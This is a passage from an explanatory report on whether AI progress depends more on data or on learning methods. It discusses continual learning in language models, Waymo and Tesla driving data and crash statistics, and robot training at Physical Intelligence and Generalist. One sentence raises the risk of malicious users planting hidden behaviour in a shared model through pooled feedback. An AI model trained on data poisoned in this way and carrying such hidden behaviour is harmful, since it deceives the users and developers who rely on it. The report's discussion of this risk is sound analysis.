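Patel doubts it because of his own experience. When he writes an essay with a model, its suggestions are bad for the first few paragraphs and then improve as he corrects them, but by the next session it has lost what it learned about his style. A coding agent that summarises its work to save space will sometimes undo an improvement that took a long time to find, because the summary left out the reason for it. Notes can improve, and a better summary would have prevented that mistake, but Patel's harder cases are skills that people can't easily put into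 words.

He also describes a biologist who spends part of her time deciding whether a dot on a slide is a macrophage, a kind of immune cell, or only looks like one. An AI researcher replied that training a model to do this would be easy. Patel agrees, but he thinks most jobs contain hundreds of such small tasks, which vary between laboratories and even from day to day, and that nobody will build a training process for each of them. A new employee learns them after a few explanations.

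Companies have released only partial versions of continual learning. Cursor's is probably the most complete, since live use changes its models' weights several times a day. But the signal is too noisy to use in small amounts, so Cursor combines the reactions of many users. One programmer's correction hardly affects how Composer treats that programmer the next day. The user data for Claude Haiku 5.5 went into ordinary training before the model's release.

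Google has published two research designs that go further. In Titans, a small memory network changes its own weights in response to surprising input, while the main model stays fixed. Nested Learning combines layers that change quickly with layers that change slowly, to protect older knowledge. Its test model had at most 1.3 billion weights. The method's lead author doubts that it is enough, and Bing Liu, who wrote a textbook on continual learning, told Transformer that it probably just makes models "forget a little bit less".

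Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, predicted that someone would solve continual learning "in a satisfying way" in 2026. In mid-2026, Patel was still writing about it as a future development. He expects developers to release early, flawed versions, and says that reaching human level may take another five to ten years.

### Whether more users make a better model

If models learn from use, a company with more users should get a better model, which should attract more users. In the Dwarkesh Podcast essay on continual learning, Patel predicts that this loop will increase the advantage of being ahead. Companies would also feel pressure to release their best models sooner. Anthropic used its Mythos model internally from February 2026 and didn't release it to the public until June. Under continual learning, the model would have missed four months of experience with public users. The delay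 suggests that Anthropic didn't consider such experience decisive at the time.

Patel doesn't expect one company to pull far ahead, however. In the essay that Grilo reposted, he points out that people once expected synthetic data and user engagement with chatbots to give the leader a lasting advantage, but competition became fiercer. Rivals copy one another's methods and hire one another's staff. He also expects diminishing returns. The first thousand copies of an AI consultant would each learn a great deal, but the millionth is unlikely to see anything important that the others have missed. He suggests improvement might follow a power law in the number of copies.

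Nobody has measured such a law, but an invented one shows what it would imply. Suppose a model's error rate E depends on its number of users N as

E = c × N^(−0.3)

where c is a constant. Doubling the number of users multiplies the error by 2^(−0.3), or about 0.81, a cut of 19%. Halving the error takes about ten times as many users, and halving it again takes a hundred times as many as at the start. A company with twice as many users as its rival would have 19% fewer errors, and as long as the ratio of users stayed the same, so would its advantage.

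For the advantage to grow by itself, 19% fewer errors would have to attract more than twice as many users. If the response is weaker, the loop can't sustain the lead. Customers might respond strongly because they can switch coding assistants in the middle of a project, but they can leave just as quickly when a competitor releases something better.

Dong and colleagues report that their model kept improving as they added data, with no sign of levelling off. That also fits a power law, whose curve never becomes completely flat, though each further gain needs more data than the last.

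Cursor's later models help test how much users matter. Rush explains in *A technical report on Composer 2* that Cursor started from Kimi K2.5, an open model, trained it further on code, and then used large-scale reinforcement learning in a close imitation of its own editor. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* reports that the next version, Composer 2.5, rivalled Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 for a fraction of the price. OpenAI has far more users, but that evidently didn't keep Cursor from catching up in coding. Cursor's own users may have helped, if only by showing the company what to imitate, but its published method relies heavily on another developer's model and on simulated practice.

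### Limits on customers' data

An AI developer can't train on work that its customers won't share. A law firm that lets a developer train on its corrections may be improving a tool that its competitors also use. Patel expects developers to offer discounts to firms that allow training on their sessions, especially for difficult and valuable work, and perhaps to withhold the best models from those that refuse. Firms will also worry about becoming dependent on one supplier, because replacing a model that had spent months learning how a firm works would be like dismissing an experienced employee and training a new one.

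Developers can avoid some of these problems by training models on their own staff's work. Dong and colleagues trained a model on the work of programmers at Tencent Cloud, and it also did well with outside users. This is harder in fields where the developer employs few experts, such as medicine or insurance.

Pooling data has risks even when customers agree to it. Patel asks how a developer would stop malicious users from planting hidden behaviour in a model that everyone shares. Much feedback also applies only to the person who gave it. A user who asks for a pasta recipe may then correct the model by saying it should be vegan, but the next person may want meat. Don-Yehiya and colleagues used a language model to sort feedback from real conversations, and it classified only 47.9% as feedback that should apply to everyone who asked the same question.

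Giving each customer a separately trained model would solve both problems but use AI chips less efficiently, because they work efficiently when they process thousands of requests at once with the same weights. Patel estimates that a large company could generate enough requests to make its own version worthwhile, but that a personal version for one individual might need over 100 times as much computing per answer.

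## Self-driving cars: road miles, simulation and better models

Driving has the longest record of learning from deployment. Google started its self-driving project in 2009, and its successor, Waymo, opened a public driverless taxi service in Phoenix in 2020, according to ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than human drivers*. Tesla used far more cars, with fewer sensors on each. Comparing the two companies gives a rough idea of how much the amount of data matters.

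### Waymo and Tesla

By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel. It drove more than half of them after the end of September 2025, when the total was just over 127 million (CleanTechnica, *Waymo Safety Hub Update Features Data From 127 Million Fully Autonomous Miles*, 2025). In September 2026 it opened in Denver, San Diego and Tampa, which brought its service to 14 cities (Compton, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*, 2026). That month it completed 1.53 million driverless rides in California alone (Hubbard, *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, 2026).

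Tesla began offering rides without a safety monitor in the car in Austin in early 2026. BGR's *Tesla's Robotaxis No Longer Have Safety Drivers In This US City* mentions claims that the monitors were following in other cars. Tesla's total reached 380,000 unsupervised miles in late July and more than a million by 3 September, according to James (2026), in *Tesla Robotaxi fleet hits one million*. In November, Fort Worth became the seventh city where Tesla offered such rides, according to *特斯拉Robotaxi沃斯堡上线，无安全员服务开启* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家. In mid-2026, Waymo had driven about 700 times as many miles without a human driver as Tesla had.

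Yet Tesla had access to far more driving data. Its customers own millions of cars with cameras, and many use driver-assistance software that they must supervise. Waymo had only about 4,000 cars in August 2026, according to *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised* (Bonk, 2026). Tesla still started offering driverless rides more than five years after Waymo, which suggests that the amount of recorded driving was not decisive.

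Comparing Waymo with Tesla can't isolate the effect of data, because the companies differ in other ways. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) explains that Waymo's cars carry cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distances with lasers. Tesla relies on cameras, so a Waymo records more per mile than a Tesla does. Quartz (2026) reports that Waymo's cars drive only on roads the company has mapped in advance, while Tesla has long tried to do without such detailed maps. Both companies use simulation, but outsiders can't easily compare how much or how well. When a company removes the human driver also depends on how much risk it will accept. The comparison still shows that a very large supply of driving video was not enough to give Tesla an early driverless service.

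### Finding the miles that matter

A driving system learns very little from most miles, because the events that matter most are rare. Waymo estimates that human drivers in its service areas have a crash that causes serious injury or death about once every 4.8 million miles (0.21 per million miles). *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* (Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues, 2025), a Waymo study, points out that uninteresting behaviour such as driving straight ahead dominates the data. A larger fleet helps mainly because it meets more unusual situations, and only if the developer can find them in the recordings.

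Developers usually have the cars save a clip when something informative happens, such as the driver braking hard, taking over from the software, or doing something the software would not have done. If engineers find that the system handles ladders on the road poorly, they can search the recordings for similar scenes and add them to the training data. For their study, Baniodeh and colleagues took 30-second segments from nearly six million drives, then filtered out invalid, dull and near-duplicate ones.

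Simulation can turn one recorded scene into many tests. The recording contains the road layout, the traffic lights and the position and speed of everyone nearby. Engineers put a new version of the software in control of the car and change the details. If a cyclist crossed the road in the recording, they can vary when she sets off, how fast she rides and the position of a parked van that hides her from view. Ten starting times, ten speeds and five van positions make 500 tests.

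If the self-driving car brakes earlier in simulation than it did in the recorded drive, the car behind will hit it in a simple replay, because that car only repeats its recorded movements. Developers therefore replace some of the recorded road users with models trained to react as real ones would. These models also learn from recorded driving, so they are likely to be least realistic in rare situations, which are the ones developers most want to simulate.

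### How driving models improve with data and computing

Baniodeh and colleagues measured how much a driving model gains from more data and computing power. They trained 84 networks to predict, from five seconds of traffic, how eight road users, including the Waymo car, would move over the next 11 seconds. The data covered 447,000 hours and 5.6 million miles, all driven by Waymo's human safety drivers. None of the miles came from the driverless service, so the study is about the value of driving data in general, not learning from deployment.

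For a training budget of C operations, the best network size N and the best number of training examples D grew as

N ∝ C^0.63 and D ∝ C^0.44

With ten times as much computing, a developer should make the network about 4.3 times as large and train it on about 2.8 times as many examples. At the same computing budget, the best driving model was about 50 times smaller than the best language model, which leaves more computing for training on examples. Baniodeh and colleagues suggest that driving models need so much data partly because so little of it shows the less common manoeuvres.

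The error in prediction, L, followed

L = aC^b + L∞

where a and b are constants, b is negative, and L∞ is an error that more computing does not remove. Some of this remaining error may exist because people are unpredictable. It could also come from the limited dataset, the overlap between training examples or the simplified description of each scene that the networks received.

A model that predicts traffic well may still drive badly. In an ordinary prediction test, a mistake doesn't affect what the model sees next. In a closed-loop test, the model drives a simulated car, so if it drifts slightly to the left, it must recover from its new position. Earlier studies often found that models with better predictions were not better drivers, but those studies compared models that differed in many ways at once.

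Baniodeh and colleagues gave their networks a little extra training in following a route and had them drive 30-second scenes, choosing an action ten times a second. A network failed a scene if it caused a collision or covered much more or less distance than the human driver had. Networks trained with more compute failed less often, so the gains in prediction carried over to driving, at least in simulation.

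The largest training budget was little more than 100 times the smallest, a range Baniodeh and colleagues consider too narrow to establish a law. They also increased network size and data together, so the closed-loop result doesn't show how much each contributed. Because they defined success partly as keeping pace with a human, the test could not show whether a network drove better than a human.

In a separate simulator study, *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (2026), a model trained to imitate drivers improved with more data but levelled off after about 20,000 scenes. Waymo's study used almost 60 million segments, so the early plateau may reflect the particular model and simulator more than any limit on what models can learn from driving data.

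Baniodeh and colleagues also tested whether a car could learn from other people's driving. They trained networks only on the movements of traffic around the Waymo car, then tested them on the Waymo car itself. Ten miles of observed driving were worth two to three miles of demonstrations by Waymo's drivers. That would make data much cheaper, since every car on a busy street has dozens of others in view. However, Waymo's cars had recorded all the traffic, so recordings from other sources might be worth less.

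### How many miles prove that a car is safe

A developer also needs miles to show that its cars are safe. *Driving to safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a study from the policy research organisation RAND Corporation, estimated how many, starting from the American death rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles. At the time, Google's cars had driven only about 1.3 million miles in self-driving mode.

If a system has a death rate of r per mile, the chance that it drives n miles without a death is

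(1 − r)ⁿ ≈ e^(−rn)

A developer who wants 95% confidence that its system is no worse than human drivers must drive until a system with the human death rate would have only a 5% chance of such a clean record. That happens when rn is about 3, so

n = 3 / r = 3 / (1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 275 million miles

Other standards of proof need far more driving, as Kalra and Paddock calculated.

| What the developer wants to show | Miles needed for deaths | Miles needed for reported injuries |
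|---|---|---|
| The rate is no higher than the human rate, with no such event during the test | 275 million | 3.9 million |
| The system's own rate, to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million |
| The rate is below the human rate, if it is really 20% lower | 11 billion | 161 million |

The last row uses the formula

n = r₁ × [(1.645 + 0.842) / (r₀ − r₁)]²

where r₀ is the human rate and r₁ the system's. The two numbers in brackets set the confidence at 95% and the chance of detecting a real difference at 80%. A large advantage is much easier to prove than a small one. If the system had half the human death rate instead of a rate 20% lower, the requirement would fall from 11 billion miles to about 1.1 billion.

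Kalra and Paddock calculated that a fleet of 100 cars driving day and night would take 12.5 years to cover 275 million miles. Waymo now adds about 50 million miles a quarter, according to El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026), and at that pace it passed 275 million in early July 2026. This doesn't complete the proof, because the calculation allows no deaths. One death would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles and two to about 578 million, whoever was at fault. Waymo's main tables combine deaths with serious injuries. The national death rate also includes motorways, lorries and motorcycles, so it isn't a close match for taxis on city streets. And Waymo kept changing its software, so the early miles are weak evidence about the current version.

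The evidence on injuries is much stronger. Waymo's cars had three crashes that caused serious injury or death, compared with the roughly 58 that its benchmark implies for human drivers over the same distance. They had 0.67 crashes with any reported injury per million miles, compared with 3.77 for the human benchmark. eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good* reports that an earlier peer-reviewed study of 56 million miles found similar advantages, including 92% fewer crashes with pedestrians.

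The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American insurers fund, made its own comparison in a preprint, *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), using federal reports of crashes from 2021 to 2024. Companies had to report even trivial incidents that a human driver would not have told the police about, so the researchers estimated which were comparable and kept 22% of the 736 incidents. ConsumerAffairs reports that over about 50 million driverless miles, Waymo's cars had 68% fewer police-reportable crashes and 81% fewer injury crashes than human drivers. TechSpot adds that the cars drove mostly on low-speed streets, which makes the comparison with ordinary drivers less exact.

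The IIHS could not calculate rates for Waymo's competitors because only Waymo had volunteered its mileage. Tesla's driverless service began after the study period. Its first million miles would have been too few even for the injury test in the table, which requires 3.9 million miles without an injury.

Training a self-driving system and proving it safe require different kinds of miles. The 5.6 million miles in Waymo's training study are about 2% of the 275 million needed to prove safety. Training miles can come from human drivers or simulators, and developers can choose the most useful ones and train on them repeatedly. To prove safety, the system itself has to drive in ordinary traffic, without anyone choosing the scenes. A better learning algorithm could greatly reduce the training miles needed but would do little to reduce the miles needed for the proof. Kalra and Paddock recommend adding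 simulation and other tests, but a developer then has to show that the simulator predicts real crashes. Proving that even an excellent system is safe could therefore take years, which would delay its adoption without limiting its capability.

### Why roads took longer than games

Safety also slows learning. According to Transformer, Narayanan and Kapoor give this as one reason why self-driving cars took decades while AlphaZero took hours. AlphaZero could lose millions of games without hurting anyone, but a car that makes a bad mistake can kill someone. Its developer must therefore test each change in simulation, then with a human ready to take over, then on a few streets, before the car can drive in the harder situations that would teach it the most.

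Waymo still works this way. On 8 July 2026 it was preparing to remove the human supervisors from its cars in San Diego, Las Vegas, Tampa and Denver, according to *Waymo will soon go fully autonomous in four more cities* (Holt, 2026). Public service began in three of those cities eight weeks later. AlphaZero's chess training took four hours, so it could have been repeated more than 300 times in those eight weeks.

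Safety probably doesn't explain the whole delay. The networks in Waymo's study are Transformers, a design introduced in 2017. They were trained on 5.6 million miles of driving, only about four times what Google's cars had driven by 2015. Google could have collected that much within a few years, but nobody yet had a network that could use it so well. Better algorithms therefore explain part of the progress. However, the study's networks handled only prediction and planning, and relied on another system to identify the objects around the car.

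Tom Davidson and others who expect rapid progress point out that people learn to drive with about 20 hours of practice. Waymo's study used about 22,000 times as much driving. On this view, self-driving cars have taken decades because the learning method is weak, and AI researchers who found a better one could avoid most of the slow rounds of feedback.

But a learner driver brings years of other experience. A 16-year-old who has been awake 15 hours a day has spent about 88,000 hours watching things move, avoiding collisions and guessing what people will do. If all of that counts, Waymo's networks had only about five times as much experience. This comparison favors the networks, because all of their data was about traffic and most of a teenager's life is not. On the other hand, a teenager learns from raw sight, while the networks received a list of objects and their positions. New drivers also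 crash more often than experienced ones, so 20 hours of practice isn't enough to meet the standard a driverless taxi needs.

The learner's earlier experience may explain most of the gap, but little of that experience comes from driving. A model with enough general knowledge of objects and people, perhaps from pretraining on video, might also need much less practice on the road.

### What a new city requires

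One test of this is whether recent general-purpose models have reduced the miles a company must drive in a new city. Waymo has been opening cities faster. In February 2026 it started service in Dallas, Houston, San Antonio and Orlando, its first launch in several cities at once (SVDaily, *Waymo Launches in Four New Cities*, 2026). In October it added nearly 250 square miles of coverage in five areas within a week (Lambert, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*, 2026). Better models could explain this pace, but so could more money, more staff and practice at opening cities.

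Waymo's safety reports cover only miles driven with nobody at the wheel. They exclude earlier miles, when human drivers map the streets and specialists supervise tests. Outsiders would need the earlier mileage for successive cities to tell whether each new one requires less of this driving.

Waymo's crash rates give some indirect evidence about whether driving skill carries over between cities.

| Area | Driverless miles to June 2026 | Waymo's injury crashes per million miles | Human benchmark | Difference |
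|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 92.1 million | 0.56 | 1.95 | −71% |
| San Francisco Bay Area | 82.4 million | 0.67 | 6.71 | −90% |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 million | 0.86 | 2.49 | −65% |
| Austin | 21.1 million | 0.52 | 3.25 | −84% |
| Atlanta | 8.6 million | 0.81 | 6.44 | −87% |

The cars were not clearly safer in cities where they had driven more. Austin had the lowest crash rate and Los Angeles the highest, though the cars had driven less than a third as many miles in Austin. This suggests that much of what the system learned in its first cities was useful in later ones. But Waymo removes the human driver only when it considers the system ready, so the figures don't measure how much preparation each city took. Atlanta's rate is also based on only about seven crashes. In the IIHS study, Waymo's overall crash rate in Austin was 4% higher than that of human drivers, though the researchers warned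 that they had little data from Austin.

More driving overall has not visibly changed the comparison with human drivers either. Waymo reported 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers over its first 170 million miles, and the figure was still 82% at 271 million. Both figures are cumulative, so they respond slowly to recent improvement, and Waymo was expanding into new places at the same time. Nearly half of the remaining injury crashes were rear-end collisions, many of which the car in front can do little to prevent.

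Tesla's expansion is harder to interpret because its other driverless taxis had been operating in Dallas since April, months before the Cybercab arrived there in November. Teslarati's *Tesla Cybercab without steering wheel and pedals expands public rides to Dallas* (2026) takes the Cybercab's arrival as a sign that Tesla's software and data transfer to new environments, but the company already had experience in the city.

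## Robots: whether the shortage is of data or of learning ability

A self-driving company can record data wherever people already drive. Developers of general-purpose robots have no such supply, because hardly any of these robots are in use yet. The robots still handle objects much less reliably than people do, and roboticists disagree about whether this is because the robots have too little data or because their learning methods need too much.

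### The 100,000-year gap and the remote-control argument

The best-known estimate of the shortage comes from Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley. In *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year "Data Gap"*, Goldberg (2025) estimates that a person would need about 100,000 years to read and view the text and images used to train a vision-language model (a language model that also takes in images). Robots need video paired with the motor commands that produced each movement, and the web has almost none. When he wrote, the largest dataset of this kind held about one year of recordings, which many people and robots had collected in just under a year. At that rate, collecting as much data for robots would take about 100,000 years.

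The result depends heavily on the assumption of a constant rate of data collection. If the amount collected each year doubled annually, the total would pass 100,000 years' worth after 17 years. The estimate also assumes that a robot needs as much movement data as a vision-language model needs text and images, and nobody knows whether it does. Goldberg accepts that training on ever more data will eventually produce general-purpose robots, but asks how long that will take.

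Robot data collection has already sped up. In November 2025 the company Generalist AI reported 270,000 hours of data, about 31 years' worth, and was adding more than 10,000 hours a week. At that pace, 100,000 years of data would take about 1,700 years to collect. *ActionCodec2* (2026) cites a model from the Chinese company Xiaomi that learned from over 100,000 hours of data.

Dwarkesh Patel thinks robots need so much data because they learn poorly. In the December 2025 essay that Grilo reposted, he calls robotics "an algorithms problem, not a hardware or data problem". People need very little training to do useful work with today's robots by remote control, so he concludes that the hardware is good enough and that a system that learned as people do would largely solve robotics. In his view, companies visit a thousand different homes to teach robots to pick up dishes only because they lack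 such a system.

This is a strong argument about hardware, at least for tasks that remote operators can do. It is weaker about data, because the operator has spent decades handling cups and cloth, just as the teenager learning to drive already has years of other experience.

### How a robot learns to fold a shirt

Physical Intelligence, a company that wants one model to control any robot, has described its training methods in detail. It starts with a vision-language model that has about 4 billion weights and can already recognise a shirt, then adds a smaller network that produces movements.

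Next come the demonstrations. An operator moves the robot's arms by remote control while the system records the camera images, the positions of the joints and the operator's commands. Training adjusts the weights to increase

log π(a | o, ℓ)

where a is the operator's next short sequence of commands, o is what the robot observes, and ℓ is the instruction, such as "fold the shirt". The model learns to do what the operator would have done.

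Imitation has two weaknesses. The robot can't become better than its demonstrations, and a small error can put it in a situation that no demonstration covered, where it is likely to make a larger one. Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *π∗0.6*, tried to overcome both by having the robot practise. A person marks each attempt as a success or failure, and an expert sometimes takes control to correct a mistake. A second network learns to predict how many steps remain until the task is done. For any stretch of N steps, the advantage is

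A = steps remaining before − steps remaining after − N

Suppose the network predicts that 1,000 steps remain, and 50 steps later it predicts 900. The robot has come 100 steps closer in 50 steps, so A is +50. If the robot instead drops the shirt and the prediction rises to 1,200, A is −250. Each movement in the training data is labelled good if A is above a threshold and bad otherwise, except that the expert's corrections are always labelled good. The model trains on both kinds of movement and in use receives the "good" label as part of its instructions, so failed attempts are useful for training too.

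### What practice added to demonstrations

Amin and colleagues compared the final model with one that had trained on demonstrations of the same task but had not practised it.

| Task | Time limit | Effect of practice |
|---|---|---|
| Folding T-shirts and shorts | 200 seconds | About 50% more successes per hour; success rate above 90% |
| Folding varied laundry, tested on button-up shirts | 500 seconds | More than twice as many successes per hour; about half as many failures |
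| Making a double espresso | 200 seconds | More than twice as many successes per hour; about half as many failures |
| Assembling boxes for a factory | 600 seconds | About twice as many successes per hour; about 90% success at both folding and labelling |

Much of the gain was in speed. The robot already folded T-shirts well after the demonstrations, and practice mainly made it faster. Practice could also correct a specific error, as in a test where the robot had to fold a shirt with the collar facing up, starting from a position in which the earlier model often failed. After two rounds of 600 attempts, it succeeded 97% of the time.

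The robots made few attempts. For the T-shirts, they made 300 in each of two rounds, which at 200 seconds each is at most 33 hours of robot time. DeepSeek's R1-Zero made roughly five million attempts. At the T-shirt pace, that many could take one robot about 32 years, and somebody would have to crumple the shirt again each time. While the model practised, people reset the scene, judged the results and stepped in, and Amin and colleagues list this reliance on people as a limitation.

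The learning method mattered as much as the robot's practice. When the researchers applied two established reinforcement learning methods to the same recorded attempts at folding T-shirts, neither produced a much better model than training on demonstrations alone.

### Unfamiliar homes and unfamiliar robots

π∗0.6 needed a separately trained version for each task. Its successor handles many tasks with a single set of weights. Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026), in *π0.7*, trained it on demonstrations, on videos of people and on attempts by earlier models, including the specialists. It roughly matched the specialists without practising any task separately, and it was faster than them at varied laundry and boxes. A version trained without the earlier models' attempts did worse.

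Two of their experiments bear directly on the dispute. In the first, they ranked laundry demonstrations by quality and speed and trained models on the best 30%, 50% and 80%, and on the full set. Some models also received labels describing each demonstration's speed, quality and mistakes. As the dataset grew and its average quality fell, models with the labels kept improving, while models without them could get worse. Whether the extra demonstrations helped therefore depended on how the developer used them.

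The second experiment compared a model trained without the 20% of the robot data that had the most varied tasks with a model trained without a random 20%. Both had the same amount of data, but the first did much worse on short tasks it had not seen. This favours collecting more data, provided it comes from new tasks.

Ai and colleagues also tested π0.7 in four kitchens and two bedrooms that were not in its training data. In each of 14 scenarios, the robot had to follow three to six instructions, such as tidying items or wiping up a spill. It followed many more of them than Physical Intelligence's two previous general models. One of these, π0.5, could already clean an entirely new kitchen or bedroom in April 2025, according to the company. Across all the experiments, π0.7 often succeeded more than 90% of the time on tasks in its training data and 60–80% of the time on new tasks, or on familiar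 tasks with a new robot.

The robot could not do longer new tasks without help. It could not cook a sweet potato in an air fryer when simply asked to, but it could when a person talked it through the steps. The researchers then trained a planning model on those spoken instructions, and the robot did about as well without the person, though nobody had demonstrated the movements. They caution that they can't be sure which tasks are really new, because such a large dataset may contain related skills.

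One experiment partly tests the remote-control argument. Ten expert operators, with an average of 375 hours' experience, tried to fold shirts with a large industrial robot they had never used for this task. They succeeded 80.6% of the time. π0.7, which had learned shirt folding on smaller robots, succeeded 80% of the time. So a current model can transfer a skill to another robot about as well as experts can on their first attempts. But the model and the operators had both already learned to fold shirts with robots, and Patel's claim is about how little practice people need to learn. People still need far less, since 375 hours is a small fraction of the tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations used to train π∗0.6.

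Robots with these models have started doing paid work. RoboHorizon's *Physical Intelligence AI Hits 92% Autonomy in Real-World Robot Trials* (2026) reports that a laundry robot at a dry cleaner's worked without human help 92% of the time. Remote specialists step in when it needs help, according to a partner's account published by Physical Intelligence. In October 2026 the company opened a test version of a service that lets customers upload their own data and adapt its models to their robots, which suggests many uses still need some local data.

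### Half a million hours of human hands

Generalist relies much more on the amount of data. Its *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction* describes recordings from thousands of homes, warehouses and workplaces. Generalist later explained that people had worn low-cost devices during millions of ordinary activities, and that pretraining had used no robot data. TagTeam's *From folding boxes to fixing vacuums, GEN-1 robotics model hits 99% reliability* describes the devices as wearable pincers that record small movements and video. Using them avoids the slow, awkward motion of remote control, and a company does not need to buy a robot for each worker.

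Generalist claims that its models improve predictably with more pretraining data:

L(D) = (D_c / D)^α

Here L is the error in predicting the next action on a given task, D is the number of recorded action sequences, and D_c and α are constants fitted to the results. To test this, the company pretrained models on different amounts of data, trained each one further on 16 sets of tasks, and measured the error. The pretraining data and the task data were collected by different people in different places, so the models could not simply have memorised the tasks.

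A model that predicts recorded actions well may still drop things, so Generalist also tested its models on real robots, without telling the evaluators which model they were testing. More pretraining led to more successes, whether the models had 5.6 hours of task data or over 550. Models with 1 billion weights soon stopped improving as the data grew, while those with 6 or 7 billion kept improving. Generalist also found that the quality and variety of the data mattered more than its volume, in line with the experiment on π0.7.

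GEN-1, which followed in April 2026, was pretrained on over 500,000 hours of data and needed about one hour of robot data for each task. Generalist reports success rates for three tasks.

| Task | No pretraining | GEN-0 | GEN-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Servicing robot vacuum cleaners | 2% | 50% | 99% |
| Folding boxes | 13% | 81% | 99% |
| Packing phones | 42% | 62% | 99% |

Pretraining clearly made a great difference, but the cause of the improvement from GEN-0 to GEN-1 is harder to identify. The average failure rate fell from about 36% to 1% while the data roughly doubled, and Generalist also changed the pretraining method, added reinforcement learning and improved how the model runs. Some other tasks did not reach a 99% success rate.

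In August 2026 Generalist reported something closer to the quick learning that Patel has in mind. *GEN-1.5 Embodied Foundation Models are One-Shot Learners* describes a model that can attempt a new task after one demonstration of 3 to 12 seconds, which it keeps in its context window. Its success rate averaged 59% across ten tasks, such as opening a jar or taking money out of a wallet, and rose to 83% with five minutes of demonstrations and ten small updates to the weights. The tasks were short and simple, and skills learned from a single demonstration were easily disrupted.

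Physical Intelligence and Generalist both sell robot models, and all these success rates come from the companies themselves. Humanoid Guide's *Generalist unveils GEN-1.5 for one shot physical learning* points out that Generalist's announcement included no independent validation. Physical Intelligence gives more detail about its methods and failures, which makes its results easier to assess but doesn't replace testing by outsiders.

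### What simulation and video can replace

Simulation would let developers reset and repeat physical practice. Thousands of simulated robots can fall over at once without damage, and a program can reset them all. This works well for walking. Goldberg says that developers can train robots in simulation to fly, walk and even do backflips, and that the skills carry over to real machines.

He says the same approach is notoriously unreliable for handling objects. The reason is the sim-to-real gap, the drop in performance when a system trained in simulation is used in the real world. When a gripper picks up a glass, the result depends on exactly where the edges touch, how the materials give and how tiny surface irregularities affect friction. An error of less than a millimetre can make the robot drop the glass. These properties are very hard to measure and model, so a robot can learn the wrong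 movements from a simulation that looks perfect. Cloth is harder still because it changes shape wherever the robot touches it.

Walking is an easier problem for a robot than working in a kitchen, where it needs to cope with the physics of everything it picks up. A walking robot mostly needs an accurate model of its own body, which its designers know, and it can correct a slightly misplaced foot at the next step. Developers can also randomly vary the ground and the robot's weight in simulation, so that the real floor falls within the range it trained on.

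YouTube holds about 35,000 years of video, by Goldberg's estimate, and much of it shows people cooking or folding laundry. But video doesn't record forces or motor commands, and researchers can't reliably recover precise three-dimensional finger movements from a flat image. Goldberg doesn't expect a solution in the foreseeable future.

Developers have since found ways to use video without solving that problem. π0.7 can work with a second model, pretrained on web images and video, that generates a picture of how the scene should look a few seconds later. π0.7 then works out the movements. When Ai and colleagues tested a robot on moving food from the microwave to the fridge, the reverse of what its training data had always shown, the pictures were critical to its success. The pictures also helped π0.7 fold shirts with the unfamiliar robot.

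Similarly, GEN-1.5 could perform some tasks on a real robot after a single demonstration from a simulator, although its pretraining had included no simulated data. In both cases, the cheap data showed what to do, while physical experience supplied most of the knowledge of how to handle objects. Such data could greatly reduce the number of separate tasks people have to demonstrate, though it would not replace physical data.

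### Data from robots at work

Goldberg proposes putting robots to work sooner so they can collect data on the job, as Waymo's taxis do. He would combine learning with conventional engineering, which divides a problem into parts that engineers can test and repair separately. Ambi Robotics, which he co-founded, built package-sorting machines this way. Over four years the machines together sorted more than 100 million packages and recorded 22 years of data, which the company used to develop a package-stacking machine. The Robot Report describes a heated debate among roboticists over whether to rely on conventional engineering or on collecting more data.

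Ambi's machines are the clearest case in robotics of deployment data leading to a new skill, but such data can be narrow. Ambi's 22 years of package-sorting data is more than twenty times the size of the largest remote-control dataset that Goldberg described, yet it includes no laundry or dishes. If variety matters as much as Physical Intelligence and Generalist found, a robot that does one job all day soon stops collecting the data that a general-purpose robot needs.

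### Two readings of one curve

Generalist's formula seems to show that the shortage is of data, since error falls as the hours of data increase. If α were 0.2 (an invented value), halving the error would take 2^(1/0.2), or 32, times as much data. Someone who blames the shortage of data would conclude that the company should collect it.

But D_c and α depend on the learner as well as on the task. In the formula, error depends on the ratio D_c/D, so a learning method that cut D_c by a factor of 32 would halve the error with no new recordings. Patel could accept the curve as accurate and reply that it describes a poor learner. The labelling experiment with π0.7 supports him, because a change in method made harmful data useful.

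GEN-1.5 complicates both positions. It learns new tasks from a few seconds of experience, which is the ability Patel considers missing, but Generalist says this ability emerged from pretraining on a huge amount of physical data, without anyone training for it directly. The company also improved the architecture and algorithms during more than eight months of pretraining. The ten updates changed the weights by less than 0.15%, and Generalist compares the process to reminding the model of something it nearly knows. If that is right, the model learns quickly only when a task resembles its earlier experience, and work unlike that experience would still require a lot of data.

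Generalist could separate the effects of data and training recipe by training one model with GEN-0's recipe on GEN-1's data and another with GEN-1's recipe on GEN-0's data, as Patel and his co-author did with language models. Much of this work needs no robots, because a computer can measure how well a model predicts recorded actions. Generalist would still need robots to test whether the model that predicts better also drops fewer objects.

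## Biology and materials: AI systems that depend on laboratory experiments

Testing an idea in biology or materials science usually requires an experiment. Cells can take days to grow, animal studies often take months, and studies of patients can take years. These fields are therefore a hard test of the view that better reasoning can make up for scarce data. The best-known AI success in these fields is AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes.

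### What AlphaFold took from earlier experiments

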